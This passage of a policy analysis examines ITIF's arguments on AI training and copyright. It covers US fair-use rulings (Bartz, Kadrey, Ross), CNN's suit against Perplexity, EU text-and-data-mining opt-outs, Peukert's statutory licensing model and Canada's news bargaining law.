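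| Factor | *Bartz* (training only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (district court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | For the authors | For the authors | For Ross |
| Amount used | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Ross |
| Market effect | For Anthropic | For Meta, on this evidence | For Thomson Reuters |
| Outcome | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

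In each case, the side that won on purpose and market effect won overall. Copying entire books did not count against Anthropic or Meta on the "amount used" factor, because both judges accepted that training needs whole works. Ross won that factor because its users never saw the headnotes.

The ruling against Ross is a problem for ITIF's argument. Ross's search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Its outputs contained none of Westlaw's protected text, but the court still found the training unlawful. Under ITIF's rule, which looks for harm in what a system reproduces, Ross should have won. It lost because it had used a competitor's work to build a substitute. Ross advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

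The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026, in the first American appeals decision on AI training and fair use. Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court "went out of its way" to say this was not a generative AI case. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are less creative than most works in the larger lawsuits and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the case does matter for generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling as a disservice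 to fair use and a misreading of the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

### Who owns the market for training data?

The hardest legal problem is whether a lost license fee counts as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria both said no. Every unlicensed copier deprives the owner of a fee, so counting the fee would decide every case for the owner. But Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Mills reads the Third Circuit as holding that training is not fair wherever such a market exists or is emerging, but the court's own summary is narrower and relies on Ross's "highly similar purpose" and its aim to compete directly.

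A federal court in New York is considering the same problem in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI, where the defendants have asked the court to find fair use without a trial. In a brief opposing them, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that licensing markets are already robust, and cites deals such as Amazon's with the New York Times and OpenAI's with the Associated Press. *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 appeals court decision that binds this court, is a useful precedent for the Alliance. The appeals court ruled against a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable way to sell licenses.

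In its June 2026 filing, ITIF cites the growing number of voluntary licensing deals as a reason not to require licenses by law. But as these deals become more common, copyright owners can more easily show that unlicensed training costs them sales. ITIF admits that the deals also suggest developers are capturing value without paying for it, but it treats this as a policy problem rather than a threat to the fair use defense.

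The same filing describes the case law badly. Its endnote on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* claims that both courts found training on "lawfully obtained works" to be "quintessentially transformative" fair use. Only Alsup used that phrase; Chhabria called Meta's use highly transformative. More seriously, Meta had taken the *Kadrey* books from pirate libraries, and the endnote omits Chhabria's warning that training will often be unlawful. The main text acknowledges that some courts have refused fair use where the AI product competed directly with the source. That describes *Ross*, but the endnote for that sentence doesn't cite the case.

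ITIF also cites the Copyright Office's 2025 report selectively. It correctly notes that the Office considered fair use likely to permit some training and declined to endorse compulsory licensing. But the Office also said that commercial training on vast numbers of works, to produce material that competes with them, goes beyond established fair use, especially when the developer obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm and thought that the fair use defense for unlicensed training should be weaker where licenses are available. The report does not bind judges, and the Office released it only in a pre-publication version.

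American courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use as of November, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both 2025 decisions addressed particular uses and relied on the evidence in each case. In June 2026, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October, and Mills reports that they accuse it of getting around technical protections. If they can prove that, Castro's defense of lawful access would not cover the case.

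In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House took the position that training AI on copyrighted material does not break the law, but recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts. Castro had also expected the courts to decide.

### Do data rules explain America's lead?

ITIF also argues that countries with restrictive rules will lose AI development to countries without them. In its March 2026 paper on public data, Castro wrote that American organizations produced 40 notable foundation models in 2025, compared with 15 in China and 3 in the European Union. He said the gap "may reflect differences in access to training data, among other factors."

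The year is wrong. The figures are for 2024, because Castro cited the April 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which could not have counted 2025's models. They also cover notable AI models generally, and Europe rather than the EU.

The comparison is weak evidence about copyright. The EU has had an explicit exception for text and data mining since 2019, while American developers have had only an uncertain defense that they must argue case by case. Japan has allowed most copying for data analysis since 2019, yet it has not caught up with the United States or China. These places also differ in investment, chips, cloud computing and skilled researchers. Castro's paper was mostly about personal data, where European rules are much stricter, but the same differences confound comparisons of privacy law.

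ITIF also complicated the argument when it told the European Commission that developers can train outside the EU if licensing costs rise. If so, European companies could do the same, and strict rules might move their training runs abroad without reducing the number of models Europeans make. ITIF argues more convincingly that developers who avoid European sources may build models that cover European languages and cultures less well.

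The Center has made the same case in Britain, where the existing copyright exception for data mining covers only noncommercial research. In 2025, Bhatti campaigned for a broad exception that would include commercial training. The government had initially preferred an exception that let copyright owners opt out, but musicians, writers and other rightsholders fought it, and ministers dropped that preference in their March 2026 report without choosing a replacement. Kilcoyne responded by complaining that Britain was lagging.

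The lawsuit over Stable Diffusion gives this complaint some support. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, but abandoned its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. British law had neither stopped a British company from building the model nor secured payment for the photographers. It is much less certain that a broad exception would have brought the training to Britain, since Stability also needed large amounts of computing power, which it rented from an American cloud provider.

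## What does ITIF offer copyright owners instead of payment for training?

In its June 2026 filing to the European Commission, ITIF offers copyright owners four things instead of a legal right to payment: enforcement against AI systems that reproduce their work, more information about training data, voluntary licensing, and a separate law against imitating performers. All four depend on separating training a model from what the model later produces. ITIF calls this the most important distinction for the Commission to draw.

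### Training and output

ITIF wants EU law to keep permitting training. It accepts that outputs can do real harm, especially to news publishers, and wants regulators to enforce existing copyright law against verbatim or near-verbatim copies. It would judge summaries and paraphrases by whether they displace the market for the original. A summary that adds information and sends readers to the source would probably be acceptable, but a product that delivers much the same content without attribution or a link probably wouldn't be.

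The distinction between training and output is harder to apply to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and a language model writes the answer from them. A company may crawl the web in advance and store copies of documents in a search index. Those copies are neither training data nor output. ITIF treats RAG as an output question, which fits the answer the user sees but doesn't clearly cover the copies in the index.

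### CNN v. Perplexity

This gap matters in CNN's lawsuit against Perplexity, which ITIF's Center for Data Innovation uses as its main example. CNN sued in a New York federal court on May 28, 2026. CNN's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other works. It alleges that Perplexity copies CNN's material into an index and feeds it to language models (the input claim), and that Perplexity's "answer engine" returns text identical or very similar to CNN's (the output claim). CNN also alleges trademark violations, saying that Perplexity's products invent offers of paid access to CNN's premium content and attribute made-up reporting to CNN.

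In *The CNN-Perplexity Lawsuit Is Not Just Another AI Copyright Case*, Maldonado warned policymakers against treating the suit like the ones over training, since Perplexity allegedly reproduces CNN's journalism almost word for word and in real time, without sending readers to CNN's site. She thought existing copyright law could handle this and that the trademark claims might be even stronger. If Congress did act, she wanted it to preserve latitude for training but clarify that near-verbatim AI copies of paywalled and other copyrighted content, made for commercial purposes, are not fair use.

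Her rule for Congress is narrower than the test in ITIF's filing two weeks later. An answer engine could rewrite an article enough to escape the rule and still satisfy a reader who would otherwise have opened the article. Copyright does permit some of this rewriting. Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* quotes Perplexity's spokesperson responding to the suit with "You can't copyright facts," and facts are much of what readers want from news.

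On August 21, Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026) asked the court to dismiss the output and trademark claims, but not the input claim. Perplexity argues that a direct infringer must deliberately cause the copying, and that only the user does this, by typing a prompt. Its main precedent is a 2008 appeals decision that a cable company was not directly liable for what customers recorded and played back on its remote video recorder. Perplexity adds that CNN makes specific allegations about only seven of its thousands of works.

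The comparison with a video recorder seems weak. A viewer chooses which program to record, but when a user asks Perplexity a question, its software chooses which articles to fetch and how much of them to repeat. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune have made a related argument in their own suits, that Perplexity cannot blame users for the outputs of a system it built, as Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) notes.

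The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion in CNN's case. If it accepts Perplexity's argument, ITIF's claim that existing law covers outputs will be weaker. CNN could try to hold Perplexity responsible for its users' infringement, but Perplexity says a 2026 Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, limits such claims to services that induce infringement or are tailored to it. CNN would then depend heavily on its input claim, which ITIF's distinction fits least well. Perplexity argued in an earlier suit that compiling a searchable database is fair use. Courts have accepted that defense for Google Books, but Google Books shows short extracts rather than writing out the whole answer as Perplexity does.

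Publishers have also tried competition law. Penske Media accused Google of making publishers accept AI summaries in order to appear in search, and a judge dismissed the suit on September 30, according to Bryant (2026) in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. That ruling does not decide CNN's copyright claims.

### Disclosure and performers' voices

Copyright owners can't sue or negotiate if they don't know that a developer used their work. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. ITIF would have the summaries identify sources, the periods covered and the scale of use. It would also let owners with good-faith grounds for suspicion ask whether a developer had trained on their works, without requiring the developer to reveal its weights or methods.

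This is a real concession, because two months earlier ITIF's own analyst, Omaar, had called the disclosure duties in Japan's draft code technically infeasible. But ITIF does not say how quickly a developer must answer or what should happen if the answer is false. The information is also much less useful to an owner where training needs no permission, because the owner may learn only that a developer used the work lawfully and for free.

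For performers, ITIF wants a European law against unauthorized commercial impersonation. It would base the law on personality rights rather than copyright, which protects a recording but not the voice in it. The law would cover unknown performers as well as celebrities and make exceptions for uses such as parody, dubbing and education. It would not require permission to train on recordings. A voice actor could therefore stop an advertisement that uses a clone of her voice, but not one that uses a synthetic voice trained on thousands of actors and resembling none of them, even if those actors lost work to it.

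### Five objections to mandatory licensing

ITIF gives the Commission five reasons not to make developers pay for training data:

1. Nobody can identify every owner in a dataset of hundreds of billions of words, or measure what each work contributed to the model.
2. Developers would train elsewhere and avoid European sources.
3. Most of the money would go to collecting societies and large media companies rather than to individual creators.
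4. A compulsory scheme would crowd out the voluntary deals that developers are starting to make.
5. Training is only one use of copyrighted work, and a license limited to it would miss RAG and other services that developers want to offer.

The third objection also counts against ITIF's alternative. The publishers Maldonado says have deals with Perplexity include Gannett, TIME and Le Monde, and a developer is less likely to negotiate with a freelance photographer than with publishers like these. The fifth objection supports a broader license as much as it supports no license. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for press publishers to have full control over the use of their content in training, inference (running a trained model) and RAG, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*.

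ITIF told the Commission that it endorsed the framing of the European Parliament's resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, because Parliament separated training from output and kept the exception for text and data mining. ITIF left out much of the resolution, in which Parliament also called current law insufficient for licensing and recommended a supplementary legal framework.

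ITIF concedes that the deals behind its fourth objection also show that curated content has value, but rightsholders say they prove that a licensing market already works. CNN's history with Perplexity supports the rightsholders' argument. CNN says the two companies negotiated a term sheet, and Perplexity announced CNN as a launch partner for its Comet Plus subscription before the talks failed. *How CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens, suggests that this history could defeat a fair use defense.

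These deals are good evidence that large publishers can sell access to current news, but much weaker evidence of a market for every blog post in a training set. ITIF's argument has a problem too, because Maldonado herself calls copyright litigation the "legal backstop" that often brings companies to negotiate. If the law plainly allowed free training on public web pages, publishers would lose that backstop for training, though they could still sell paywalled articles and the right to reproduce text in answers.

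### An economic model that favors compulsory payment

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, to study these choices. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, Peukert (2025) found that statutory licensing worked best under most of the assumptions he tried. Under a statutory license, developers may train on everything but must pay a royalty set by a public authority.

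His model starts from how much users value AI, which he calls A:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use. μ is the supply of new works divided by the supply needed to keep the data current, capped at 1. The exponents γ and m set how much missing and stale data lower A. If creators produce only 80 percent of the new works needed and m is 0.5, A falls to 0.8^0.5, or about 89 percent of its full value. For a given royalty, the combined benefit to users, AI firms and creators, before subtracting the cost of new works, is proportional to the square of A, so it falls by 20 percent.

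A royalty on AI companies' revenue can pay creators to close that gap, but it also raises prices for users. The best royalty in the model is therefore roughly the smallest one that closes the gap. With Peukert's baseline numbers, total benefits are $98.8 billion a year under a statutory license, $84.6 billion in a licensing market where both sides have equal bargaining power, $79.8 billion if developers may train freely, and $73.9 billion if owners can opt out. The opt-out does worst because it removes works from training without paying for any new ones.

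Peukert agrees with ITIF that tracking individual works is unrealistic, but a royalty on revenue doesn't require it. This only partly answers ITIF's first objection, because someone must still divide up the money. Peukert also shares ITIF's concern about intermediaries. In the model, high administrative costs or weak competition among AI companies can push the best royalty toward zero.

Peukert's ranking depends heavily on the assumption that creators will produce less if nobody pays them. The main evidence is a handful of studies of stock photo platforms, several of which found drops of about 20 percent. Those results may not apply to newspapers or novels, and Peukert says his figures are illustrations rather than policy advice. Creators might also dislike his preferred policy. Under the statutory license, they receive about $2.2 billion and spend almost all of it making the new works, while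 in the licensing market they keep $32.2 billion. His case for compulsory payment is mainly that it makes AI cheap and useful by paying creators just enough to keep supplying it.

### What happened in Canada

Maldonado uses Canada's Online News Act, which required large platforms to bargain with news outlets over payment, as evidence that compulsory payment can backfire. Meta responded in 2023 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Maldonado cites an estimate by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian university research project, that publishers lost about eleven million views a day and that local outlets suffered most.

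This shows that a platform may leave when it has little to lose by leaving. But Google stayed and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which Maldonado doesn't mention. The comparison with AI is also loose, because Facebook sent readers to publishers and they lost those readers when it left, while a developer that stops training on a newspaper takes no readers away. Answer engines send few readers in any case. Maldonado herself cites a figure from TollBit, which sells content licenses, showing that AI search tools sent publishers 96 percent less traffic than Google search. And if a country charged a royalty on AI revenue, as in Peukert's model, a company could not avoid it just by dropping that country's news.

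Maldonado concluded only that badly designed mandatory licensing can fail, and said it was not "inherently wrong." Fifteen days later, the filing to the Commission recommended rejecting mandatory licensing for training data.

### Voluntary and binding opt-outs

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining unless the copyright owner opts out. Owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone. The file doesn't block crawlers, but in the EU a developer that ignores a valid opt-out loses the protection of Article 4. ITIF describes compliance in the United States as voluntary. Judge Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt.

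ITIF would rather reward developers with a safe harbor for respecting opt-outs. Castro's March 2026 report would also require them to filter out sensitive personal data and disclose in general terms what they trained on. Maldonado's version omits the disclosure requirement. The EU filing mentions only opt-outs and specifies that the protection would be from copyright liability.

In the same filing, ITIF contradicts itself about Article 4. It opposes "legally restricting AI training inputs" under the directive and asks for voluntary compliance instead, but it also calls the opt-out framework "the right structural approach" and recommends preserving Article 4. ITIF probably prefers voluntary opt-outs but would accept binding ones to avoid mandatory licensing, and it should have told the Commission so.

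The two approaches might differ less in Europe than they seem to. A safe harbor is useful only if developers face liability outside it. The EU has no general fair use defense, so a developer that ignored an opt-out would risk liability under either approach. An American developer could give up the safe harbor and still claim fair use. If Congress also protected training as fair use, as Maldonado wants, the safe harbor would give developers little copyright reason to respect opt-outs.

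ITIF also wants opt-outs to cover training but not inference. A publisher could then tell a developer not to train on its articles, but the same signal would have no legal force against an answer engine that fetched them. This is hard to reconcile with ITIF's view that publishers suffer the clearest harm from answer engines. Robots.txt also works poorly for individuals, since a freelance writer, for example, doesn't control a newspaper's website. ITIF recognizes this and suggests shared tools for opting out individual works.

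### One newspaper article under four sets of rules

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an investigation that anyone can read for free. A developer copies it for training. Later, an answer engine fetches the article and returns most of it word for word.

| Rules | Training, no robots.txt opt-out | Training despite an opt-out | Near-verbatim answer, with or without an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US law | The newspaper can sue, but the developer will claim fair use | Much the same; ignoring the file is not in itself an infringement | The newspaper can sue, but may have to show that the company, not the user, made the copy |
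| ITIF's proposal, in the US | No required payment; the newspaper can ask about use and seek a deal | The developer loses the safe harbor but can still claim fair use | The newspaper can sue, with fair use ruled out if Congress adopts Maldonado's rule |
| EU law | Article 4 probably allows the copying, without payment | Article 4 does not protect the developer, so the newspaper can sue | The newspaper can sue; Article 4 does not permit republication |
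| Mandatory licensing, as Peukert models it | The newspaper gets a share of the royalties | The same share; it cannot refuse | A license for training alone leaves it to sue under ordinary copyright law |

An American newspaper must register its copyright before it can sue, which CNN does routinely but a small newsroom may not. A European newspaper may have to show that the copying took place in Europe. Getty's training claim in Britain failed over where the copying took place.

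ITIF's proposal helps the newspaper most when the answer engine repeats its reporting word for word. If the engine reported the investigation's findings in different words, the newspaper would have a weak claim under all four sets of rules. The newspaper could earn money from that use under a license that also covered answer engines, but ITIF would leave such a license to voluntary negotiation.
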